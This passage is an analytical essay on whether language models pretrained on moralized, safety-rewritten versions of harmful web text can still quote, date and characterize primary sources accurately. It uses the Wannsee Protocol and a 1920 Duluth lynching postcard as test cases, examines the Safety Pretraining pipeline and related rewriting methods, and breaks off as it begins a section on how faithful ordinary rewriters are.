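# Can a Model Trained on Moralized Paraphrases Still Report What Primary Sources Said?

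## What a faithful account of a source requires

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Much of the corpus comes from the web, so it includes propaganda, terrorists' manifestos and the paperwork of genocides. Developers who do not want a model to repeat such text can leave it out, but some rewrite it instead. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, used the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B to turn harmful text into explanations of its risks. This kind of rewrite is a moralized paraphrase, which replaces the wording of a text and adds an explanation of why the content is wrong, dangerous or sensitive.

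Suppose a model learned about a particular manifesto only through such lessons. A historian asks which words the author used for his victims, when he published the text, and whom he hoped to recruit. The lessons may have taught the model why the manifesto is hateful, but that doesn't answer the historian's questions. No published experiment seems to test directly whether a model trained this way can still answer them.

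The manifesto is a primary source, meaning a document or recording that participants or witnesses made at the time, or a witness's later testimony. The generator model reads the manifesto and writes a paraphrase, and the model the historian uses trains on that paraphrase. If the generator leaves out a date, the historian's model can't learn it unless another text in the corpus supplies it. Other texts probably will if the document is famous, but there may be none if it is obscure.

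How faithful an account is also depends a good deal on whether the historian's prompt includes the source. In closed-book use, the model answers from what it learned in training. In open-book use, the source is in the prompt, either pasted by the historian or fetched by software. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi (2026) describe open-book systems that the European Parliament's archives and Luxembourg's national library already run. The software searches an index of digitized documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes an answer with references. A model used this way can at least copy a sentence from the prompt, whatever its training left out.

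### Quoting, dating and characterizing

Source fidelity is how closely an account matches what its source says, whether or not what the source says is true or decent. An account can quote a document perfectly and still misstate its purpose. A single fidelity score would hide such differences, so quoting, dating and characterizing need separate tests.

The minutes known as the Wannsee Protocol can illustrate all three. On January 20, 1942, fifteen senior officials of the SS, the Nazi Party and the German ministries met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Reinhard Heydrich, head of the Reich Security Main Office, chaired the meeting, and his subordinate Adolf Eichmann prepared the minutes.

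Quoting requires the exact words and the right speaker. With the Wannsee Protocol, the speaker is harder to get right. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Wannsee Protocol*, Eichmann revised a secretary's shorthand notes, replacing what he called "vulgarisms" with official language. Heydrich then reviewed the text. Nobody knows the exact words that the participants used. Quoting the document after "Heydrich said" may therefore reproduce its wording exactly and still credit Heydrich with a sentence he never spoke. The clumsier phrase "the minutes attribute to Heydrich" avoids this error.

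Dating covers place, names and numbers as well as the date itself. Finn and Khosrowi acknowledge that dates and attendance lists survive retelling better than most of a source's contents. Even these details are sometimes wrong. The page *Adolf Eichmann Defines the Term “Sonderbehandlung” during His Trial (July 18, 1961)*, from the online collection of historical sources German History in Documents and Images, has the right year in its title, but its abstract dates the same court session to 1976, fourteen years after Israel hanged Eichmann.

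Copying or translating a source can also change its numbers. The Wannsee Protocol lists Jewish populations country by country, and the entries add up to 11,292,300 if Ukraine and Belorussia count as part of the Soviet figure. *Protocol of Conference*, the English version from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, gives the total as "over 11,000,000". The transcription in German History in Documents and Images, *Das Protokoll der Wannseekonferenz (20. Januar 1942)*, gives just 11,000,000, probably because someone left out the German word for "over". A reader can spot the problem by checking the total against the whole list, which a model that had only the total could not do.

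Characterizing a source means identifying its genre, purpose, stance, tone and intended audience. This takes more judgment than dating it, but an account can still be plainly wrong. Many short accounts give the correct date and place of the Wannsee meeting but get its purpose wrong, saying that the Nazi leadership decided there to murder the Jews. *The Meeting on January 20, 1942*, published by the House of the Wannsee Conference, the memorial at the villa, calls it incorrect to place the decision there. The participants were carrying out what their superiors had already decided, and Heydrich wanted to assert his leading role and involve the ministries. Other points of characterization remain open. The historian Peter Longerich, whom the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum cites, reads the minutes as guidelines approved by Heydrich's office, rather than only a record of a discussion.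 A faithful account would call the document edited minutes and attribute that reading to Longerich.

### Fidelity, truth and endorsement

An account can be faithful to a dishonest source. In the minutes of the Wannsee Conference, Josef Bühler, who represented the German administration of occupied Poland, calls Jews a danger as carriers of epidemics and asks for their removal as fast as possible. A writer who attributes this claim to Bühler reports the document accurately without asserting or endorsing the claim. The writer can also call it a lie, as long as that judgment is plainly the writer's own.

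A paraphrase misreports a source when it attributes the writer's correction to the source. One passage of the minutes describes sterilization as voluntary for people of part-Jewish descent whom the regime might exempt from deportation, but the next sentence makes it a condition of staying in the Reich. The word "voluntary" is a sham, so a well-meaning paraphrase might read, "The protocol called for forced sterilization of those exempted." That is a fair description of what would have happened to these people, but it is wrong as a report of the passage. The error matters because a few pages later Wilhelm Stuckart of the Interior Ministry objects to the administrative work involved and explicitly proposes compulsory sterilization. The paraphrase removes the difference between his proposal and the plan he wanted to change, so a historian can no longer use it to establish what each official contributed.

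Quoting a lie accurately still spreads it, and some readers will skip the attribution. That is a good reason to surround the quotation with context, and it may be a good reason to withhold some texts from some users, but it doesn't affect whether an account of the text is accurate. A developer may decide to give up some fidelity for safety, but needs to measure fidelity separately to know how much the model loses.

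### The euphemisms of the Wannsee Protocol

The most quoted passage of the Wannsee Conference minutes is also the hardest to paraphrase, because the German text of the minutes contains no word for killing. In this passage, Jews who can work are to go east in large labour columns, building roads, and most of them will drop out through natural reduction ("durch natürliche Verminderung"). Because the survivors will be the toughest, they will have to be treated accordingly ("entsprechend behandelt werden müssen").

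The court that tried Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 had no doubt about what the Wannsee minutes meant. Nizkor's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, an English text of the verdict, gives the judges' reading: "the weak would die from overwork and the strong would be killed." Eichmann supported this reading under cross-examination. When counsel asked about the "various types of possible solutions" discussed at the end of the minutes, he answered that the participants had discussed various ways of killing. A student who reads only "natural reduction" and "treated accordingly" may miss this meaning. According to an audio guide from the House of the Wannsee Conference, the writers chose their language to obscure the violence, and a reader can only infer the mass killings. A rewrite that states the meaning plainly therefore helps the student.

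A moralized paraphrase also removes evidence. The euphemisms show how the perpetrators wrote to each other. Doerr (2002), in *Nazi-Deutsch/Nazi-German*, a lexicon of the regime's vocabulary, treats such code words as proof that the people who used them accepted the regime's aims, actively or passively. In this case a named official also took out coarser language, which is another fact about the meeting.

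Moralized paraphrases also make documents harder to compare. The Jerusalem judges quote an agreement of September 1942 between Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, and the justice minister, Otto Thierack, on handing certain prisoners to the SS for "extermination through labour". They remark on the open use of that term because the regime usually disguised such things. They could notice this only because they had the documents' original wording. If a generator model had already changed every euphemism to "murder", the documents would look alike.

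A plain restatement also tends to fill gaps. The minutes leave out what was to happen to Jews who could not work, as an article on the History News Network points out. The omission is glaring because Bühler remarks in the same document that most of the two and a half million Jews in his territory were unfit for labour. A paraphrase reading "all of them would be killed" states what the regime went on to attempt, but hides its absence from these minutes. Historians still argue over such points. One of them, reviewing Longerich's book on the conference in The New York Review of Books, reports broad agreement on the origins of the genocide but differences over how to interpret this meeting. A paraphrase that settles the meaning adopts one interpretation without telling the reader that there are others.

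The judges in Jerusalem avoided most of this by quoting the passage first and then interpreting it. Longerich did much the same in his book. In an interview with the German public radio station Deutschlandfunk (2016), he described putting the protocol on the left-hand pages and his commentary on the right. Readers get the plain meaning and can still see the original wording.

### Checking the wording

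Even the judgment's quotation is not quite right. In its English text, the survivors "will be given special treatment". That phrase normally translates *Sonderbehandlung*, a Nazi code word that does not appear in the German minutes. Someone relying on the judgment would wrongly list the minutes among the documents that use the term.

Translations made for general use also contain errors. *The Wannsee Protocol (January 20, 1942)*, from German History in Documents and Images, reproduces the translation that American prosecutors used at Nuremberg. FN-sambandet, the United Nations Association of Norway, hosts another, titled *Protocol of Meeting*. The published versions differ from the German in ways that change the facts.

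| Point in the minutes | German | Nuremberg translation | Yad Vashem | FN-sambandet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fate of the survivors | "entsprechend behandelt" | "treated accordingly" | "suitable treatment" | "suitable treatment" |
| Hitler's approval of the deportations | "nach entsprechender vorheriger Genehmigung" | "provided the Fuehrer agrees" | "appropriate prior authorization" | "appropriate prior authorisation" |
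| Where Jews could buy foreign papers | Romania | Hungary | Romania | Romania |
| Possible result of reviewing an exemption | against the person | against the person | in the person's favour | against the person |

The wording about Hitler is the serious error because it affects any account of when he approved what. In the German, he had approved the deportations beforehand, while in the Nuremberg version his consent is still to come. The swap of Hungary for Romania is a simple slip. Dan Rogers of the University of South Alabama later revised the Nuremberg text, and a note in the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *The Wannsee Protocol* says that some changes correct mistakes in "an obviously hasty translation".

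These are careful institutions working on one of the most studied documents of the century, and none of them was trying to soften or moralize it. Anyone who tests a model on the protocol should therefore check its answers against the German text, or at least against a named translation. A tester who used only the Nuremberg version would mark "Romania" as an error.

### What historians, moderators and researchers need

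Historians need a document's wording and its provenance, meaning where it comes from and how it reached its present home. Fox (2026), in *Using Generative AI in Historical Practice*, already recommends that they use language models to search and analyse sources. An essay on PHDN, a website about Holocaust denial, describes self-styled "revisionists" who argue that the Wannsee Protocol is a forgery or that every established historian has misread it. A moral lesson doesn't answer either claim. A useful answer starts with provenance, and specifically the archive reference given in the House of the Wannsee Conference's *Protocol and documents*: the Political Archive of the German Foreign Office, R 100857, sheets 166 to 188.

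A faithful account also includes the chain of custody, and here too a short version misleads. According to the English introduction in German History in Documents and Images, the prosecutor Robert Kempner discovered the Wannsee Protocol in Berlin in 1947. In the fuller account from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, American troops seized the Foreign Office files in April 1945, a microfilming officer named Kenneth Duke found the protocol among them in late 1946, and Duke alerted Kempner in March 1947. A Holocaust denier could exploit this discrepancy if a historian could not explain it.

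Content moderators can often do without the archive reference, but they need slogans and coded terms in their original form, along with some idea of what a person who uses them intends. When asked at his trial whether *Sonderbehandlung* meant killing, Eichmann replied, in the translation from German History in Documents and Images, "It also means killing, yes", then listed deportation and transfer to arms factories as other meanings. He had a motive to obscure the word's meaning, so his list is poor evidence of how often it meant anything milder. But the word worked as a code because it also had an innocent sense. If a model's training text replaced *Sonderbehandlung* with "murder" throughout, the model would have little basis for interpreting the term in a post, and even less for telling a neo-Nazi's joke from a museum caption.

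Researchers who study the language itself have the strictest requirement, which is unaltered data. A linguist counting euphemisms in Nazi correspondence, or a political scientist building a classifier for extremist writing, cannot use even accurate paraphrases, because the results would reflect the generator model's vocabulary. Even an ordinary transcription loses information they could use. Finn and Khosrowi list changes of ink or handwriting, differences between versions and traces of editing among the things that disappear when an archive digitizes a page, and they regard an AI assistant's answer as one more layer of interpretation. A model is useful to these researchers mainly for finding the document, and their analysis has to start from the original text.

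## How harmful text is turned into lessons

Pratyush Maini and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, designed the pipeline in *Safety Pretraining* and published the prompts they gave the generator model. They trained small models with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their software first scores each web page for harm, and the score determines how the page is used, even if it reproduces a historical document. The safest pages go into the corpus unchanged, LLaMA-3.1-8B rewrites the middle group, and the worst become dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request.

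### Scoring pages for harm

The pages come from FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, mainly from a subset that a classifier had labeled educational. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored a sample of them from 0 to 5, with a short reason for each score. Two cheaper tools then scored the rest: the language model Qwen 2.5-7B, using the same rubric, and a small classifier trained on the scored sample. When the two disagreed, the higher score was used.

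| Score | Examples from the rubric | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No violence, adult themes or references to illegal activities | Kept as it is |
| 1 | Mild profanity, casual mentions of stressful topics | Rewritten |
| 2 | Brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversial topics | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes, insults to social groups, moderate violence | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories | Refusal dialogue, then moral education article |
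| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats, calls to action against groups | Refusal dialogue, then moral education article |

A terrorist's manifesto scores 4 or 5 on this scale, so it becomes a request that an assistant refuses. The rubric requires the scorer to consider context, but it has no separate rule for quotations or historical documents, and the scorer must assign the highest applicable score. The Wannsee Protocol could receive almost any score. Bühler's remark about Jews and epidemics is hate speech, which would justify a 5, but a classifier that missed the meaning of the bureaucratic language might give the same pages a 2.

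The rule for a score of 0 may matter more. An honest account of a genocide has to mention violence and crime, so a museum's page about the Wannsee Conference probably wouldn't get a 0 either. The pages that could supply a date missing from the rewritten protocol may therefore have been rewritten too.

Some of the published output suggests that this happens. *moral education permissive*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains the pipeline's moral education articles whose sources have permissive licences. One article comes from Wikipedia's timeline of racial tension in Omaha, Nebraska, and another from a United States Forest Service page about wildlife and fish. Both sources had scored 4. The licence filter kept under 3% of the articles and favoured encyclopaedias, fan wikis and government sites, so these examples can't show how common such scores are. But Maini and colleagues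 tuned the scoring to catch as much unsafe text as possible, and they acknowledge that their combined scorer scores some harmless pages too high.

### What the rewriting prompts ask for

For pages scored 1 to 3, Maini and colleagues mention twelve prompts and print seven. The printed prompts are for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED talk, a YouTube Kids video, a conversation between a parent and a child, and a conversation between two friends, all aimed at middle school students (roughly 11 to 14 years old). The software picks a prompt at random for each page.

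The podcast prompt tells the model to keep "all core ideas" but to remove or rephrase "harmful, traumatic, or propaganda-like content". These instructions conflict when the source is propaganda, because its core ideas are the propaganda-like content. Most of the prompts also require every sentence to be safe when read in isolation. A longer version of the teacher's script, which worked best during development, warns about "potentially harmful ideas, quotes, and knowledge" and leaves the model to decide what to filter out.

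Quotations are the hardest material to preserve under these demands. A slogan from a manifesto is not safe in isolation. A skilled writer could fit the slogan, its author and a rebuttal into one sentence, so the prompts don't strictly rule out quoting. But none of the seven requires exact words or the speaker's name, and an 8-billion-parameter model writing for children will probably paraphrase because it is easier. In the two conversation formats, a fictional parent or friend also voices the source's ideas, so the real speaker can go unmentioned.

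A date like "January 20, 1942" is safe, but the prompts don't protect it. They mention ideas, and in one case knowledge, but never dates, names, places or numbers. In the example Maini and colleagues give, a postcard of a lynching in 1920 becomes a picture "from a long time ago". A developer could probably prevent much of this loss by adding one line to each prompt.

The instructions about tone make a source harder to characterize. The textbook prompt requires the model to turn any idea that is too harsh into "a neutral, educational statement", and the podcast has to be warm and end on a positive message. Neutral wording could make a blunt document euphemistic. For example, a neutral restatement of the agreement between Himmler and Thierack would hide the openness that struck the judges in Jerusalem.

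None of the printed prompts tells the rewriting model to mark which statements come from the source and which are its own commentary. A model trained on the rewritten text has no reliable way to separate what an official wrote from the imaginary teacher's commentary.

Maini and colleagues knew that rewriting could lose facts. Their first prompt, tried on the much larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, asked for the main points without explicit details. The output was "overly sanitized" and often skipped critical details. A second prompt asked for educational context and a disclaimer, which produced wordy text that still left out key points. They then switched to the teacher's script, with instructions to retain as much knowledge as possible and not to eliminate any ideas. They also had GPT-4o write exemplary rewrites and asked it how to change the prompt so that the smaller models would omit less.

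The researchers report that the revised prompt preserved more factual information, but they base this on their own reading of samples and give no count of omissions before or after the revision. They chose the 8-billion-parameter model for the final run because it offered the best balance of speed, fluency and contextual depth. How many dates or names it loses per page is unknown.

### From refusals to moral education

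For pages scored 4 or 5, the prompt omits the instruction to keep the source's ideas. The generator model writes a dialogue in which a user makes a request containing "problematic elements from the original text". The assistant politely declines, explains the problem and may suggest an alternative. The prompt lists categories of harm such as malware, fraud, harassment and disinformation, but none for historical documents.

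A manifesto fits this format badly. Its author becomes an anonymous user, and the claims the author published as fact become things the user wants from a chatbot. The title, date and intended readers are kept only if the generator model includes them in the request.

The moral education articles are a step further from the source, because the generator model writes them from the refusal dialogue without the original page. The model must focus on the ethical principle "rather than the specific request/refusal exchange". Maini and colleagues prompt it only for the ethical message of the refusal, though they say the conversion retains informative value.

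Some of the published articles are much more general than their sources. In *moral education permissive*, the Wikipedia article on Arthur Thistlewood, whom the British authorities hanged in 1820 for plotting to murder the cabinet, has become "The Importance of Respect and Sensitivity in Research and Creative Projects". An article about a Soviet tank division has become advice on the privacy of veterans and their families. At least one source is a period document, a set of literary notices from *Popular Science Monthly* of August 1890, which the generator model turned into a guide to criticizing sacred texts respectfully. Other articles keep more of the source. The one based on Wikipedia's page about the soap maker Lever Brothers mentions the company and forced labour in its opening lines.

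The dataset also records the web address of each source page, which helps anyone who wants to check an article. But the address is in a separate field, so a model trained only on the article's text does not learn where the article came from.

### The case for rewriting over deletion

Maini and colleagues argue against deleting harmful pages, though that would be simpler, because deletion discards information and a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They tested the second claim directly.

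The researchers trained models on different mixtures of data, then taught each one to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After this, all of the models refused most harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it a little further, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Even harmless training of this kind can make a model refuse less often. Afterwards they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils.

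| Training data | Attack success rate | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| With rewrites of pages scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on everything, which is an argument against deleting harmful text. *Safety Pretraining* credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its own figures moral education produced the smallest of the three improvements. The order in which the ingredients were added may matter, since each was added on top of the previous ones. The headline figure of 8.4% comes from a version that also tags harmful text during training and uses the tags to steer the model's output. The researchers found no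 increase in refusals of harmless requests.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same group, found a similar result. The researchers started adding the rewrites and refusals at the beginning of training, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Before any instruction training, the models trained only on safe text throughout produced the most unsafe completions. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those for which the rewrites and refusals began after 20% or 60% of training. This is a useful repetition of the earlier work but not an independent one, because it reused the same datasets and model size. Sam and colleagues also acknowledge that the runs differed in how much synthetic text they contained.

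For small models, the safety case against simply deleting harmful text looks fairly good. The case for replacing a source's wording is weaker, because the ablation in *Safety Pretraining* didn't test faithful, unmoralized summaries or originals paired with commentary. Either might have reduced attack success just as much. The drop may have come from exposure to the subject, the moral explanation, or the absence of the original words, and the ablation can't separate these effects.

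The other reason, lost information, clearly matters to historians, since rewriting a document leaves some trace of it in the corpus and deleting it may leave none. But rewriting and deletion cause different errors. A model that was never trained on a document may respond that it has no information about it, or may make up an answer. A model that learned about the document from a lesson may give a confident description of the lesson instead.

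### The claim that historical knowledge survives

Maini and colleagues use the Holocaust as their example of what rewriting preserves. They write that the variety of formats ensures the model learns about such events "while fully appreciating their tragic consequences". In their results, they say that models trained this way retain critical knowledge.

The evidence is the average score on nine standard benchmarks, which cover school science, common sense, arithmetic, trivia and general academic knowledge. The model trained on raw text averaged 42.8%, the one trained with rewrites averaged 43.5%, and the one trained with refusals and moral education as well averaged 42.9%, despite a small drop on the trivia test. None of the nine benchmarks tests knowledge of what particular documents say. MMLU, the academic benchmark, does include history, but the models scored between 27% and 29% on it,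 close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four options.

A bigger problem with this evidence is that the benchmarks may not detect a loss of factual coverage. Maini and colleagues argue that training on safe text alone risks a significant loss of this kind, yet the model trained only on pages scored 0 averaged 42.7%, almost the same as the others. If that model did lose coverage, the loss barely affected its scores, so the benchmarks would probably miss a similar loss caused by rewriting.

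The researchers also counted how often phrases from a list of harmful expressions appeared before and after rewriting, and they present the sharp drop as a success. The list includes "commit genocide", "mob lynching" and "execute prisoner", all of which a historian of atrocities might need. They note that the count shouldn't reach zero, because an explanation of a sensitive topic has to name it. But the counts only measure how often the phrases appear, so they can't show whether the facts survived.

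Sam and colleagues describe the goal of the same rewrites more modestly, as "conceptual coverage", so that a model "knows about" a topic. The prompts suit that goal reasonably well, but a model could know a good deal about the Holocaust in this sense and still misquote the Wannsee Protocol.

### Whether the originals stayed in the corpus

If the original pages were kept in the training data with their rewrites, a model could learn the wording from the originals and the judgment from the rewrites. The available descriptions suggest that most originals were not kept, although this differs between versions of the model.

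In the ablation, the second run keeps only the pages scored 0, and the later runs add synthetic text to that base. The description includes no step that restores the other originals. The file names on the group's Hugging Face page, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, are consistent with those originals being left out. One model's name includes "score0_rephrase123_mild_ref45", which most likely means original text for score 0, rewrites for scores 1 to 3 and refusals for scores 4 and 5. Sam and colleagues also say the earlier work effectively modified the full corpus before pretraining began.

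The versions with harmfulness tags seem to differ. *Safety Pretraining* describes inserting the tags into unsafe passages of the raw data, and the same file name continues with "metadata45", so these models were probably trained on at least some original text scored 4 or 5. If so, the corpus could, oddly, keep a manifesto's original wording, interrupted by warning tags, but include a museum's account of it only as a children's podcast.

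The released base model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, appears to be an untagged version, because its model card points to a file whose name lists rewriting, refusal and moral education but not tags. The card gives a total of 600 billion tokens but no breakdown by source. The project page labels both the training recipes and the models "Stay Tuned!", though the models have since been released.

Some original wording may remain in the training data, in pages that both scorers wrongly rated 0. The public set of rewrites may also be incomplete. To reach the 100 billion tokens that the researchers report, its 14.8 million rows would have to average almost 7,000 tokens each, which is very long for a script aimed at children. A historian can reasonably assume that the untagged model was trained on few originals of harmful documents, but would need to check any particular document before relying on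 that.

### Two methods that change less

Two methods from 2026 also rewrite harmful training text, but each tries to keep more of the original.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite short hateful statements so that they keep their meaning and lose their toxic language. Their method, HSPD (Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification), begins with a prompt that tells a general language model to produce a non-toxic version. A smaller model trained on hate speech runs alongside it. At each step, the software lowers the probability of the words that the hate-speech model favours most strongly by comparison with the general model. It generates 18 candidates at different levels of randomness and ranks them by this formula:

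score = λ × (1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

A classifier rates toxicity from 0 to 1. To measure similarity, another model turns the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software calculates how closely the lists point in the same direction. Shao and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in their main experiment, which gives low toxicity and high similarity equal weight. A candidate with toxicity 0.1 and similarity 0.85 would score 0.875, higher than the 0.825 for a closer paraphrase with toxicity 0.3 and similarity 0.95.

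They fine-tuned GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, on 640 of the rewrites. For the kinds of hatred covered in training, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% to 18%. In a separate comparison, choosing the best of three candidate rewrites raised the average similarity to the original from 0.847 to 0.869, but toxicity also rose slightly. A high similarity score mostly means that two texts are about the same thing, so changing "fifteen officials" to "fifty officials" might hardly affect it.

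HSPD does not add a moral lesson, so its output is not a moralized paraphrase. In one published sample, the speaker still admits to feeling uneasy when a Black man enters the shop. This preserves the speaker's stance better than a refusal dialogue would. But the rewriting removes vocabulary that content moderators need, including an anti-immigration slogan and several coined antisemitic terms. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken tone, sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric, which all matter when characterizing a source.

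In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) rewrite much smaller units of text. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, divides a document into chunks of 128 tokens. The model being trained reads the earlier chunks in their original form, however hateful, and learns to produce the next one. If the next chunk is unsafe, a second model can supply a safer continuation as the target.

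Tan and colleagues trained the rewriter to leave safe passages alone by rewarding it for a safe chunk only if it copied the text exactly. By the end of training, about 98% of the tokens in safe chunks matched. For an unsafe chunk, the reward was the average of a safety score and a quality score. The quality judge looked for coherence first, then factual accuracy and general quality. The reward did not measure whether the rewrite agreed with what the original chunk said. About 63% of the tokens overlapped between unsafe chunks and their rewrites.

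This design answers one objection to rewriting whole documents, that the model is never exposed to unsafe input. It doesn't solve the historian's problem, because the model is given a hateful passage as context but trained to steer away from it, and so gets little direct training in reproducing the passage.

In models trained from scratch, learning from the rewrites alone raised the average safety score from 85.2 to 96.7 and barely changed the quality of the writing. The best-known result from the paper's experiments on an existing model is a rise from 76.9 to 91.1, but that version used no rewrites. Instead, a judge chose between the original chunk and sixteen attempts by the model itself. Tan and colleagues improved factuality in a separate experiment, with a judge that treated the original text as the reference. They found that training for safety did not also improve factuality, so a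 developer who wants both has to reward factuality as well.

| Method | What the generator model rewrites | What it has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Pretraining*, scores 1 to 3 | The whole page | Core ideas |
| *Safety Pretraining*, scores 4 and 5 | The whole page, as a refusal and then an article | The ethical message of the refusal |
| HSPD, by Shao and colleagues | A short hateful text | Overall similarity of meaning |
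| Self-Improving Pretraining, by Tan and colleagues | The next 128 tokens, if unsafe | Exact wording of safe chunks; safety and quality elsewhere |

### Use in commercial models

Very little is public about whether commercial developers train on moralized paraphrases. The methods above come from research papers whose experiments use models far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Meta's researchers do not say that the company's products use their method.

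The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more conventional approach. Automated filters detected, removed or redacted unwanted content before pretraining, including sexual material and personal data. Training on the principles the model should follow came afterwards. The report's account of data filtering does not mention rewriting harmful pages as lessons. This is evidence about one model, and other developers may do something different without publishing it. A historian who uses a commercial chatbot usually cannot find out whether it learned about a document from the original, a paraphrase, or both.

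## Checking a rewrite against its source

Researchers who build rewriting pipelines sometimes publish the rewrites, which lets anyone compare them with the original pages. The checker first splits the source into atomic facts, which are claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. "Fifteen officials met in a villa on the Wannsee on January 20, 1942" contains at least a number, a place and a date. The checker also lists each quotation with its speaker, then looks for every listed item in the rewrite and gives it a mark.

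| Mark | What the rewrite contains | Example, if the source has "January 20, 1942" |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same fact in the same detail | "20 January 1942" |
| Blurred | A vaguer statement that is still true | "during the war" |
| Changed | A statement that conflicts with the source | "January 1943" |
| Lost | Nothing on the point | |

A quotation counts as kept only if the words and the speaker both match. Finally, the checker reads the rewrite from the beginning and lists every factual statement that the source does not support. The checker does not list a judgment such as "this was cruel" unless the rewrite attributes it to the source.

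Two ratios summarize the result:

fact recall = source facts kept ÷ all facts in the source

fact precision = supported statements ÷ all factual statements in the rewrite

Omissions lower recall, inventions lower precision, and changed facts lower both. Vague wording lowers only recall. As a summary of the Wannsee Protocol, "Some Nazi officials once held a meeting" has perfect precision but leaves out almost everything in the document. The prompts used to produce moralized paraphrases encourage general statements like this, so a developer who measured only precision could report an excellent score for rewrites that had lost every date.

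### A postcard from Duluth

The example printed in *Safety Pretraining* is short enough to check completely. The source is a web page showing a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption of a few lines. The page contains about ten facts and no quotations, not counting the copyright line and the comment form. The generator model turned it into a conversation between a child and a parent.

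| Fact in the source | In the printed rewrite | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a postcard | "a picture of a postcard" | Kept |
| It shows lynchings | "They were called lynchings" | Kept |
| The year was 1920 | "a long time ago" | Blurred |
| The city was Duluth | | Lost |
| The state was Minnesota | "our country" | Blurred |
| There were three victims | "some people" | Blurred |
| The victims were Black | | Lost |
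| Two were still hanging | "some people hanging" | Blurred |
| The third was on the ground | | Lost |
| Lynching postcards were popular souvenirs in the United States | | Lost |

The rewrite keeps two of the ten facts, which gives a recall of 20%. Half credit for the four blurred facts would raise that to 40%, and full credit to 60%, so a recall score means little unless the checker explains how blurred facts were counted. Giving them no credit suits historians, who can't cite "a long time ago" as a date. Some of the marks are also debatable. Another checker might decide that "our country" is too vague to count as a trace of Minnesota.

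The victims were Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. The rewrite does not name them, but neither does the caption, so the generator did not remove their names. The check compares the rewrite with the text the generator was given, not with everything historians know about the event.

The generator did lose every detail that would identify the event, so someone who read only the conversation would have no year, city or state to search for. It also left out the souvenir trade, which makes the postcard harder to characterize. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Duluth Lynchings*, dozens of white men stood smiling for the photograph, which then went on sale as a souvenir postcard. In the rewrite, the parent calls the picture a reminder of a time when people did hurtful things. That is reasonable to tell a child, but it describes what the picture means now and leaves out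 why people printed it.

The printed conversation contains about eight factual statements. The source supports five of them: that the picture shows a postcard, that it is old, that people are hanging in it, that this happened in the speaker's country, and that such killings were called lynchings. It does not support the statements that the victims hung from trees, that lynching was often connected to racism, or that some people at the time did not believe in equality. Precision is therefore 5/8, or about 63%.

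The statement about racism is true, and the method is meant to add explanations like it. Precision measures only whether the source supports a statement, so a checker has to look elsewhere to find out whether each addition is true.

The men were hanged from a light pole, not from trees. According to the Minnesota Historical Society, the mob threw a rope over a light pole at a street corner a block from the jail. The headline of the Duluth Herald's *Infuriated Mob Takes Three Negroes from Police Station* (1920), printed the next day, continues "Hanging Them to Light Pole". Without Sanctuary, a collection of lynching photographs, reproduces a copy of the postcard with a handwritten note on the back that also says the men were "hanged to a pole".

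The generator probably added trees because they are common in accounts of lynching. The Minnesota Historical Society begins its article by noting a widespread belief that lynching happened only in the South. Duluth is a northern city, and a crowd estimated at 10,000 took part in the attack. The rewrite dropped the city and added trees, which brought the account closer to the stereotype that this case contradicts.

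The handwritten note's writer was unsure whether the date was June 15 or 16 (it was June 15) and called the event a "race riot", although a white mob had broken into a jail and murdered three prisoners. A faithful account would preserve that doubt and attribute the phrase to the writer. Archives also make mistakes with this material. The Minnesota Historical Society's catalogue record *Postcard Image of the lynching* leaves the document date blank and spells McGhie's name in two ways.

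The printed conversation stops early, with a note that it continues. The parent may later mention Duluth, 1920 or the souvenirs, so the full rewrite's recall is at least 20%, and its precision could be higher or lower than 63%. The complete text should be in SafeWeb, the team's public dataset of rewrites. The *Safety Pretraining* project page offers the refusal and moral education datasets for download but not SafeWeb, so a reader needs the link in the paper. Even the full conversation would be a single example, which the researchers chose to show that their method works.

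### How often rewriters stay faithful

Measured rates come from studies of ordinary rewriting, which adds no moral lesson. Good web text is becoming scarce, so some researchers have a language model rewrite the same pages in new forms, which lets a model in training learn more from them. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) presents one such system, SynPro, which paraphrases a page or turns it into questions and answers.

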